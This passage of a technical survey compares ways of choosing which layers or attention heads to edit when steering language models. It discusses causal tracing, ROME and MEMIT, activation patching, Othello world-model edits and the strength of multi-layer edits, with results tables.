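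| Model | No edit | Random layer | Discriminability alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
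| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

On average, choosing a layer by discriminability alone was no better than choosing one at random. LayerNavigator gained about one point over a random layer, and standard TopoSteer gained about one and a half. The larger gain of the unit-length version comes almost entirely from Qwen 3B. Without that model, its average would be 81.1, against LayerNavigator's 81.0. In Qwen 7B and Qwen 32B, all the rules came within half a point of a random layer, perhaps because the edits were too weak in those models for their location to matter. Nguyen and colleagues used the same multiplier throughout and left the vectors at their natural lengths.

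The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, which cover five models with one, two or three edited layers. That count uses whichever version of TopoSteer did better in each comparison. The standard version won seven, lost seven and tied one. A user who must choose one version in advance cannot expect to match the 10-of-15 rate.

The poor result for discriminability conflicts with Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, who find that a closely related measure reliably identifies the best layer. Their measure is d′, which in its standard form is the distance between the class averages along the edit direction, divided by the standard deviation within the classes. For two equally large classes, LayerNavigator's discriminability is

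D = d′² / (d′² + 4).

A d′ of 2 gives 0.5 and a d′ of 4 gives 0.8, so the two measures must rank the layers identically on the same hidden states. The disagreement must come from something else, such as the standardisation, the models, the behaviours or the edit strength. Results from one set of personality traits are therefore not a good reason to dismiss readability scores altogether.

#### What skipping the edits saves

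Nguyen and colleagues also compared TopoSteer with a method that tests edits at candidate layers on labelled questions, then learns to choose layers for each prompt. That method averaged 81.3% over one to three edited layers, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer. It was ahead of TopoSteer in four of the five models, including by 6.3 points in Qwen 3B, and was 0.2 points behind in Llama 3B. Part of its advantage may come from adapting to each prompt rather than from testing the edits.

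The whole evaluation took 15.9 minutes with the method that tries edits and 8.4 minutes with TopoSteer. The saving is much smaller than the thirtyfold one Billa calculated, because building the vectors and running the final test take time whichever method selects the layers. These tests also needed only the probability of one answer per question. A score that narrows down the candidate layers could save far more time when each trial requires generating and grading whole texts, as with Wang and colleagues' 16,800 samples.

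## Causal tracing as a guide to the edit layer

Causal tracing involves changing a model's hidden states and measuring the effect on its answer, so it seems to avoid the main weakness of probes, which can detect information the model never uses. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the procedure in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a language model recalls facts, and used the results to choose which layer to edit.

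### Tracing one fact

Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They trace the fact as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the hidden state at every token and layer. This is the clean run.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. In this corrupted run the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
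3. Repeat the corrupted run, but put back the saved clean state at one token and one layer, and let the remaining layers run normally. Do this for every token and layer in turn.

The tracing effect of a state is the probability of the correct answer with that state restored, minus its probability in the corrupted run. For a similar prompt, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised that probability to 0.301, the tracing effect would be 0.300, or about a third of the lost probability.

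Meng and colleagues call this quantity an indirect effect, meaning the part of the noise's effect that passes through the restored state. If we treat the restoration as an edit, the same quantity is that edit's total effect, so self-repair can distort it.

The results are averages over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, where the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, because those states already contain the answer. The new finding was that restoring middle-layer states at the subject's last token also had a strong effect. Restoring only the layer 15 state at this token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

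In a further test, the MLPs at that token were held to their outputs from the corrupted run. Restoring a clean state in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, but restoring one in a higher layer still helped. The clean early states therefore seem to help mainly because middle-layer MLPs use them to add information about the subject.

### From the tracing peak to an edit layer

Meng and colleagues inferred that middle-layer MLPs store facts, and designed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to change facts there. They treat the MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k, so that Wk = v. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes the key produced by the subject's last token, averaged over several texts placed before the subject. It then uses gradient descent to find an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes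 W so that the key returns this output while other key-value pairs change as little as possible.

ROME changes weights, but it first searches for a new output at one layer and one token, a step that closely resembles a concept edit. The weight change then makes the layer produce that output whenever the subject appears.

Meng and colleagues tested their choice of site by applying ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they generalized best to rephrased prompts at layer 18, three layers after the tracing peak. On average, then, tracing had identified roughly the right part of GPT-2 XL to edit.

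Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to a range of layers in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They traced facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, with and without the MLPs held fixed. Holding them fixed made a large difference in the early layers but much less after layer 8, so their method, MEMIT, edits layers 3 to 8. MEMIT finds a state at layer 8 that produces the new answer, then spreads the required change across the layers. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recalculates the remainder after each step because changing one layer affects those that follow. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the edits one at a time. This result compares two editing algorithms and does not test whether layers 3 to 8 are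 the best range.

Researchers still use these layer choices and the reasoning behind them. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, applies ROME at an editing library's default layer without doing any causal tracing. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) takes its steering vectors from the layer where restoring hidden states has the largest effect. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) uses MEMIT instead of ROME because earlier work suggests that facts are spread over several layers.

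### Does tracing predict which edits succeed?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the reasoning by individually tracing 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. For many of them, the tracing effect was strongest at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, even though both methods work well on most facts.

If tracing is a good guide, a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to change there than a fact with a weak one. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine layers between 1 and 28 and calculated a rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. They measured the tracing effect by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and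 taking the largest effect at any token.

When ROME edited GPT-J at layer 6, its default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, which is 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

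To test whether tracing might be a better guide to other kinds of edit than to replacing a fact, Hase and colleagues tried five editing problems, each with four methods: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and fine-tuning either one layer or five with a limit on the weight changes. The table shows how much variance the layer explained, as a range across the four methods, and the most that tracing added with any method.

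| Problem | Aim of the edit | Explained by layer alone | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a chosen false answer | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer that the model gave in the corrupted run | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
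| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer despite noise on the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing resembles tracing most closely, since it uses the same noisy input and is also meant to restore the true answer. The relation between tracing results and edit success was clearest in fact forcing with the two fine-tuning methods. Even so, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer. The main conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, when localisation was done by setting activations to zero, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

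The layer variable explains 94.7% of the variance in ROME's scores, probably mainly because edits at layer 28, the last layer tested, failed. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer. This left little variance for tracing to explain, but even of that remainder, tracing accounted for less than a tenth in all twenty combinations of problem and method. The result was similar for rephrased prompts, where there was more room for improvement. With ROME and error injection, layer explained 27.9% of the variance in those scores and tracing added 2.4 points.

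The location of the tracing peak can also depend on how many layers are restored together. With a ten-layer window, the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. This favours layer 5 over the layers before it. When Hase and colleagues used smaller windows, many peaks moved towards the first and last layers.

### Why carrying a fact differs from being the best place to override it

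Information accumulates in the residual stream, so an edit can outweigh it without changing the layers that supplied it. Suppose that the MLPs at layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 2 to the evidence for "Seattle" at the subject's last token, and that attention reads this token at layer 20. Tracing would identify layers 5 to 7. But an edit that adds 10 for "Paris" would exceed the 6 for "Seattle" whether it is made at layer 6 or at layer 12, which contributes nothing to the original fact. Deleting layer 6's contribution would still leave 4 for "Seattle", and the model might still give that answer.

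Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact. Both teams cite the same 2021 study of reordering transformer layers, but Meng and colleagues cite it as evidence that layers are largely interchangeable, while Hase and colleagues cite it as a reason to find their own hypothesis surprising. It therefore remains unclear how interchangeable the layers are for storing facts.

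Noise also makes restoring a fact easier than overriding one. In a corrupted run, the noise has damaged most other traces of the subject, so little remains to counteract a single restored clean state. A concept edit usually acts on an intact prompt, so later layers can recover the original concept from other tokens. This would help explain why tracing was most informative for fact forcing, the only editing problem that uses a noisy input.

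Even when a restored state clearly affects the answer, the weights that produced the information may be elsewhere. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that activation experiments show where information takes effect during a run, which may be a place that only collects or routes it. Near the output, a state can have a large tracing effect because the answer is already determined, although edits there tend to be narrow.

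Tracing was more useful for choosing the token position. It highlighted the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues got their negative result for layers from weight edits to short English facts, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. That result doesn't establish that causal experiments are equally uninformative for edits to hidden states, or for concepts such as refusal and writing style.

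### Choosing attention heads for longer answers

Researchers can avoid the noise by copying activations between two real prompts, a replacement edit usually called activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) extend it to whole answers in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. Their method, GCM, chooses attention heads to edit:

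1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and save the model's answer to each.
2. Run the model on the prose prompt, but replace one head's output with its output on the verse prompt.
3. Calculate the log-probability of the saved verse answer minus that of the saved prose answer.
4. Repeat this for every head, rank the heads by their average score, and edit the highest-ranked ones.

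If patching head A gives log-probabilities of −80 for the verse answer and −60 for the prose answer, its score is the difference, −20. If patching head B gives −95 and −58, its score is −37. Head A therefore ranks higher, although the prose answer is more probable in both cases.

The researchers tested refusal, less sycophantic feedback and writing in verse on three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 pairs of prompts for each task. They edited between 1% and 100% of the heads at ten strengths, and counted an answer as a success only if another language model gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. The table shows average success over all models, tasks, edit types and settings.

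| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients | 0.40 |
| Setting each head's output to zero | 0.26 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.27 |

Choosing heads by the effect of setting them to zero worked no better than choosing them at random. A head that the model needs for its usual answer may not be able to introduce a new concept, and self-repair can also hide the importance of a missing head.

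Location mattered less when the edit was trained. For each type of edit, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made 18 comparisons between heads chosen by GCM and heads chosen by a probe or at random. At least one of GCM's three variants did significantly better in 94% of the comparisons for mean-difference edits, 78% for edits that replace a head's output with an average, and 44% for trained edits. Counting the best of three variants favors GCM somewhat, but it does so for every type of edit, so it doesn't explain the drop.

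In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a starker version of the same pattern when they edited attention heads in Alpaca-7B to make its answers more truthful. Mean-difference edits worked much better on 16 heads chosen by probe accuracy than on 16 random heads. But when they optimised the edits for each set of heads, edits to random sets often worked as well as edits to the chosen set, and about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the heads. They also optimised edits for 24 random single heads, and five of these edits matched the fine-tuned model, although none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited site normally represents the concept.

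GCM's results are evidence that a causal experiment can help choose edit sites, but they don't show that such a choice is necessary. Averaging over many settings gives higher scores to heads that tolerate a wide range of strengths, but a user needs only one setting that works. In the Qwen model, adding the mean difference at all heads with a strength of 1 succeeded on 94% of prompts for refusal and verse and 100% for sycophancy, about as well as the best selection. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that editing every head can work equally well for some models and tasks, and expect selection to matter more for more complex concepts.

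The main scores also come from the same 50 prompts that the researchers used to choose the heads and build the vectors. On new datasets, success rates were 10–30% for sycophancy, 20–80% for verse and 40–80% for refusal. GCM also edits heads from many layers at once, so its success is not direct evidence that patching can identify the best single layer for editing the residual stream.

### Restoring a natural state and adding a direction

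Causal tracing and activation patching insert a hidden state that the model produced on a real prompt. Most concept edits instead add an artificial vector, which is often much larger than the difference between the model's hidden states on two prompts. Patching a state and adding a vector can have opposite results at the same layer.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compares them on two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the experimenters shuffled their answers to hide the task. They then tried to restore the correct behaviour by changing the hidden state at the last token. As a reference, they copied in the state from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer, which made the model prefer the right answer on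 all 64 test prompts. The table gives the other effects as fractions of this reference effect.

| Change at the chosen layer only | Qwen, layer 7 | Llama, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the state from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the steering vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At its working strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering worked well at these layers, although patching alone would have suggested that they were useless for editing. But the strong edit was not always specific to the task, since three other structured directions of the same length had effects of 0.61 to 0.67 in Qwen. The paper tests only one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so its results can't show how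 often patching and steering lead to different conclusions about a layer.

Causal tracing can identify a good place to edit when a single token holds information that the model has to read. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the hidden state behind one written state at layer 12, without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random changes of similar complexity. Replacing the whole hidden state with the average for the new state worked no better than this targeted edit. The replacement identified a good place to edit here, probably because fine-tuning had taught the model to rely on that token.

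*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that patching and steering work best at similar layers, but its more detailed results are less clear. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching recovered the most accuracy at layers 24–32, while the best layer for adding a steering vector averaged 5.2 for naming capitals and 13.8 for past tenses. The patching experiment also compared two runs that both contained steering vectors, so it traced the effects of steering rather than the model's ordinary recall. A plausible reason for the gap is that a vector added early starts a computation, whereas a state copied from a later layer already contains the result.

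For an edit that adds a direction, testing the addition at several layers is a better guide than restoring natural states, because the tests use the same vector, strength and intact prompt as the final edit. Patching between real prompts is most informative when the planned edit will replace one natural state with another, or when few other tokens carry the concept.

Tracing may not save computation. Hase and colleagues needed about twelve hours on one GPU to trace their 652 facts in GPT-J, while trying one editing method on the same facts at eight layers took about eight hours.

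## Editing several layers at once

An experimenter can repeat an edit at several layers, so that later edits restore whatever the layers in between have removed. This seemed to work in *Stories in Space*, where Bigelow and colleagues found that the probe edit for happiness faded when they made it at one layer but lasted when they made it at about seven. But repeating the edit also makes the total change larger, which complicates comparison with a single-layer edit.

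### How repeated edits add up

Suppose an edit adds one unit of a concept at each of seven consecutive layers, and each layer passes on 80% of the deviation that reaches it. By the time of the seventh edit, the first unit has shrunk to 0.8⁶, or 0.26, the second to 0.33, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁶ = 3.95,

which is about fifteen times what the first edit would have left on its own. If the layers keep the whole deviation, the total is 7. If they amplify it by 10% each, it is about 9.5. A strength that suits a network in which edits fade can therefore be far too large for one that preserves them. With 80% retention the total can never exceed 5, however many layers the experimenter edits, but with amplification it has no limit.

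A different rule is to reset the concept to a target value at every layer, so each edit after the first only corrects any remaining difference from the target. The table compares the two rules with a target of one unit.

| Deviation kept per layer | One unit, first layer only | One unit at all seven layers | Reset to one unit at all seven layers | Total length of the reset edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
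| 80% | 0.26 | 3.95 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 110% | 1.77 | 9.49 | 1 | 1.6 |

None of this shows that editing several layers is better than editing one. If the effects add up, splitting a fixed total edit length among several layers gives a weighted average of what that total would do at each layer alone, which cannot exceed the effect at the best layer. In the 80% row, for example, a single edit of seven units at the seventh layer would leave 7 units, compared with 3.95 when the seven units are split across layers. A multi-layer edit can beat the best single layer at the same total length only if the network responds non-linearly.

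Editing several layers could work better than editing one if several layers use the concept and very large edits do damage. Suppose two layers, ten apart, each need a deviation of at least 1, and each step between them keeps 80% of the deviation. A single edit just before the first layer would have to be 9.3 units long to leave 1 unit at the second, so the first would receive more than nine times what it needs. Adding 1 unit before the first layer and 0.89 before the second gives each the 1 unit it needs.

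### Board-state edits in Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the board, but a small non-linear probe could still recover from its hidden states whether each square was empty, black or white. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited the hidden states to change one square and checked whether the model predicted the legal moves for the altered board.

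They expected an edit at a single layer to fail because later layers also draw on unedited information about the board from earlier moves. They therefore edited every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. At each one, they changed the hidden state at the latest move by gradient descent on the probe's error, then ran the next layer. Starting at layer 4, which meant editing five layers, worked best. The model's predictions then contained an average of 0.12 errors (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed), compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors against 2.59).

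In one example, Li and colleagues saw the network undo their edit. They changed a disc's colour at layer 5, but at layer 6 the probe decoded the original colour again. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the new colour stayed. The predicted moves changed as well, which matters because probe readings alone would be weak evidence that the network had undone the first edit.

Adding a fixed vector at each layer worked at least as well as gradient descent for this edit. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe can decode the same model's board almost perfectly if its labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". They added the probe direction for the new state once at each layer, and the average number of errors was 0.10, about the same as with the gradient method.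 For edits that emptied an occupied square, the average was 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. The probe directions were similar from layer to layer, so the additions probably reinforced one another.

Nanda and colleagues also varied which layers they edited and found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough of them. They suggest that the model may still use information written by earlier layers, or that later layers may undo the edit. Since each extra edited layer added another vector, edits to fewer layers may also have been too weak.

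*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) edits individual layers of Othello models and finds that the board representation affects the predicted move at certain layers, about halfway through the model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the need to edit several layers, because an edit can influence a prediction without replacing the full list of legal moves.

### Fixed additions, targets and limits

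Language models give a less tidy comparison of the two rules. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, tested three ways of setting the strength α of a mean-difference edit:

- **A fixed strength** of 1 or 1.5, as in ordinary contrastive activation addition (CAA).
- **A target**, using the rule from an earlier method called MERA: α = max(0, (λ − v·h)/‖v‖²). Here λ is the target for the reading v·h. The step is the same as in the closed-form probe edit of Laguna and colleagues, except that this rule never subtracts, so it can't correct an overshoot.
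- **A limit**, which is their own method, In-Distribution Steering (IDS). It makes α as large as possible while keeping the edited state in a region that contains 95% of the examples with the target behaviour.

To find that region, IDS reduces the hidden states to the main directions in which they vary. It measures how far a state is from the target class's average, relative to the spread of that class in each direction. The calculation uses the state that actually reaches each layer, so edits at earlier layers reduce how far later edits can move the state. If the state has gone past the region, α becomes negative and pulls it back. IDS edits only layers where the mean-difference direction separates the two classes reasonably well.

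The table averages their results for generated text over six models. A score of 1 means the edit corrected every answer that lacked the target behaviour, and a negative score means it did more harm than good. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a language model, so incoherent text usually scores high and repetitive text can score very low.

| Rule | Refusal | Short-term rewards | Hallucination | Perplexity on refusal prompts |
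|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit (IDS) | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 5.8 |
| Target (MERA) | −0.22 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 14.5 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 5.1 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 5.9 |

A target evidently doesn't guarantee moderate edits. On the refusal prompts, the MERA rule reduced one of Gemma-2-2B's answers to repeated fragments of words. Vogels and colleagues attribute such collapses to strong edits that accumulate over layers and tokens. However, they calibrated λ on a dataset of spam messages and applied the same value to other behaviours, whose vectors have different lengths and typical readings. The collapse is therefore better evidence against a badly calibrated target than against targets in general.

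The fixed additions may also have been at a disadvantage. In Gemma-2-2B, CAA had a strength of 1 wherever it acted but an average strength of 0.08 over layers and tokens, so it seems to have edited only about 8% of the places averaged. This may explain its low scores for short-term rewards and hallucination. On refusal, CAA nearly matched IDS and produced more natural text.

### Twelve layers against one

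In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared editing one layer with editing many, while trying to keep the total size of the edit equal. They steered Qwen3.5-9B, acting as a tutor, towards one of seven teaching moves, such as giving a hint or asking a student to justify a step. For each move, they trained twelve vectors, one at every second layer from 6 to 28. The model generated answers, a second model labelled the move in each, and the training adjusted all twelve vectors together to make answers with the intended move more probable than the others. At a steering strength of 1.5, between 81% and 89% of answers made the intended move, depending on the dataset. Above a strength of 2, the answers became much less relevant and fluent.

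The baseline was an edit at layer 20 alone, scaled up to match the combined norm of the twelve vectors. The twelve-layer edit produced the intended move significantly more often than this baseline for all seven moves.

How fair this comparison was depends on what "combined norm" means. The lengths of twelve vectors of length 1 add up to 12, but the square root of their summed squares is about 3.5. At the larger size, the single vector may have been strong enough to ruin the text. At the smaller size, the twelve-layer edit had an advantage wherever its copies reinforced one another. Trying several strengths at the single layer would have avoided the problem.

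Layer 20 may also have been a poor choice. Fawzi and colleagues took it from earlier work on Qwen models, not from a sweep for these teaching moves, and their own follow-up experiments suggest that earlier layers work better:

| Layers | Effect of removing them from the twelve-layer edit | Result of training vectors only there |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10, 12 | Worse for six of seven moves | Competitive for several moves, including four that the researchers single out |
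| 14, 16, 18, 20 | Worse for three moves | Good for two moves |
| 22, 24, 26, 28 | Worse for none, better for one | Much worse for most moves |

Each removal took away a third of the edited layers, but removing the late ones didn't weaken the edit's effect, so the number of edits alone doesn't explain why the early ones mattered. The results are good evidence for including early layers, but they don't show that editing twelve layers works better than editing the single best layer, which may well be between 6 and 12.

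*PIVOT*'s early edits probably worked so well because they start at layer 6, before which the joy edit in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did almost nothing, and because the vectors are trained on the text that the whole model produces. As with the maths vectors of Sinii and colleagues, such training favours directions whose effect lasts to the output.

### Whether the directions have to agree

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary multi-layer edits fail for two reasons. Vectors for the same concept can point in different directions at different layers and interfere with one another. Each edit also changes the hidden states that later edits act on, so the disturbances can compound.

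Their method builds its vectors from sparse-autoencoder features. It pairs features from neighbouring edited layers if they are active on the same inputs and their directions have a cosine above 0.10. It keeps the pairs that occur more often in examples of the target behaviour, such as toxic text, and averages the directions of the features in those pairs at each layer. Subtracting these averages should reduce the behaviour. A cosine of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, but it is well above what two random directions would usually have in a space with thousands of dimensions.

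Saadatinia and colleagues added ordinary mean-difference vectors at the same layers to check that the benefit did not come just from editing more layers. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The perplexity ratio compares edited with unedited text, so 1 means no change.

| Layers edited | Aligned features: fall in toxicity | Perplexity ratio | Mean differences: fall in toxicity | Perplexity ratio |
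|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.101 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.84 | 0.101 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.97 | 0.101 | 3.83 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.92 | 0.101 | 6.37 |

The extra mean-difference edits ruined the text without reducing toxicity any further. They may have overshot: one layer had already achieved the whole reduction, perhaps because almost no measurable toxicity remained, and the other three layers added more of the same edit. The two methods also applied the same multiplier, −3, to vectors of different lengths. An average of feature directions is usually short, while a mean difference keeps its natural length. Some of the apparent benefit of alignment may therefore come from making a smaller edit.

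The rest of the evidence is mixed. Saadatinia and colleagues tried seven multipliers and accepted any perplexity ratio from 0.01 to 1.5. The best acceptable mean-difference edit reduced toxicity by 0.232, about twice as much as the aligned edit's 0.113. But only two of the seven multipliers were acceptable for the mean-difference edit, compared with all seven for the aligned edit. For sycophancy, the mean-difference edit had no acceptable multiplier except zero, though weaker nonzero multipliers than the ones they tried might have worked.

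In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mean-difference edits did not ruin the text as measured by perplexity ratio. Their ratio rose from 0.29 with one edited layer to 0.72 with four, which is closer to normal. The aligned edits had ratios of 0.06 to 0.10. Ratios this low can indicate repetitive text, and the lower limit of 0.01 does little to exclude it.

A more direct test of alignment changes only which features the method selects. The table shows how much the target behaviour fell, and a dash means the perplexity ratio was outside the accepted range.

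| Features used | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, several layers | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No alignment requirement | — | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Opposed directions only | — | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Aligned, one middle layer | — | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

Opposed directions did worst wherever a comparison was possible, which supports the idea that vectors can work against each other. Dropping the alignment requirement alone mattered less, except for sycophancy in Gemma. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on the toxicity prompts mean little, since the results varied by about 0.2 from prompt to prompt and there were only 50 target prompts.

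The last row is also evidence against editing several layers in Llama. Editing one layer reduced sycophancy by 0.193 with a perplexity ratio of 1.04, while editing several reduced it by only 0.128 with a ratio of 1.49. The two edits were equal for toxicity.

### Choosing the layers together or one after another

Researchers usually build all the vectors from the unedited model. Once an earlier layer is edited, the later layers receive different hidden states, so their vectors and scores may be out of date. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested two protocols with their TopoSteer score and competing scores. In the *simultaneous* protocol, they score every layer of the unedited model and edit the highest-scoring ones together. In the *sequential* protocol, they edit the best layer, run the examples again with that edit active, recalculate all the vectors and scores, and choose the next layer.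 Choosing three layers sequentially takes three runs through the examples instead of one.

The table gives the probability, in percent, of the answer that matches a personality trait, averaged across five models. Without any edit, the average is 75.3.

| Selection rule | One layer | Two, simultaneous | Two, sequential | Three, simultaneous | Three, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
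| LayerNavigator | 77.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| TopoSteer | 78.0 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| TopoSteer, unit length | 79.2 | 83.1 | 82.5 | 82.2 | 81.4 |

Measuring again, as the sequential protocol does, didn't help TopoSteer. The protocol gave the higher probability in only 3 of 20 comparisons, which covered TopoSteer's two versions, the five models, and edits to two or three layers. For random choice and LayerNavigator, it was slightly worse with two layers and slightly better with three.

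The second measurement may add little because the first edit adds the same vector to the examples with the trait and to those without it. If later layers respond roughly linearly, both groups shift by about the same amount, so the new vector, which is the difference between their averages, barely changes. If the second layer comes before the edited one, its hidden states don't change at all.

This also means that the sequential protocol doesn't prevent overshooting. Suppose the two groups are 4 units apart at both layers, and the first edit moves a state by 4. The groups will still be 4 units apart at the second layer, so the second edit adds another 4, although the state has already moved the full distance. A rule that resets the state to a target would add nothing at the second layer, because the state would already be at the target.

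Adding layers helped some models and harmed others. Editing layers simultaneously with the unit-length version raised the probability in Qwen 3B from 71.8% with one layer to 77.6% with two and 79.7% with three. In Llama 3B, it rose from 72.8% with one layer to 81.4% with two, then fell to 77.4% with three. Nguyen and colleagues added every vector at full strength, so the total size of the edit grew with each layer. Editing a single layer at two or three times the strength might have produced some of the same gains.

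### A different number of layers for each input

If the best layer varies between inputs, as Gadgil and colleagues found in *Where to Steer*, the best number of layers may vary too. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* tests this on yes-or-no questions about personality traits, with two models of 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. For each new question, the method works as follows:

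1. One small predictor ranks the layers by how much an edit there should help, and another predicts whether "yes" or "no" is the answer that matches the trait.
2. The method edits the highest-ranked layer and measures the probability of the predicted answer. It then tries the top two layers, the top three, and so on, up to a limit of three or five.
3. It stops when the gains level off or the model no longer gives a clear yes or no, and keeps the number of layers that worked best.

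The method edited an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. Across both models, it raised the probability of the matching answer by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 8.6 when it always edited three layers. Perplexity rose by 2.0 instead of 3.2, but the difference came mostly from one trait in Llama, a desire to create allies. For Llama's other traits at full strength, choosing the number of layers had almost no effect on either measure.

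For that trait, repeating the edit at more layers can also overshoot abruptly. When each edited layer received a full-strength vector, the researchers counted 30 cases of severely damaged text with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. The main cause seems to be the total size of the edit. With one fixed choice of four layers, full-strength edits lowered the probability of the matching answer in Llama by an average of 4.0 points and raised perplexity by 143. Half-strength edits at the same layers raised the probability by 10.1 points and perplexity by only 3.2.

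They halved the vectors because their second schedule divides the strength by the square root of the number of layers. That division would keep the combined length constant if the vectors were perpendicular and later layers passed them on unchanged. But in Llama's middle layers, where edits worked best, the vectors had an average cosine of about 0.65. Three vectors of length 1 with that cosine have a combined length of 2.6, which dividing by √3 reduces only to 1.5.

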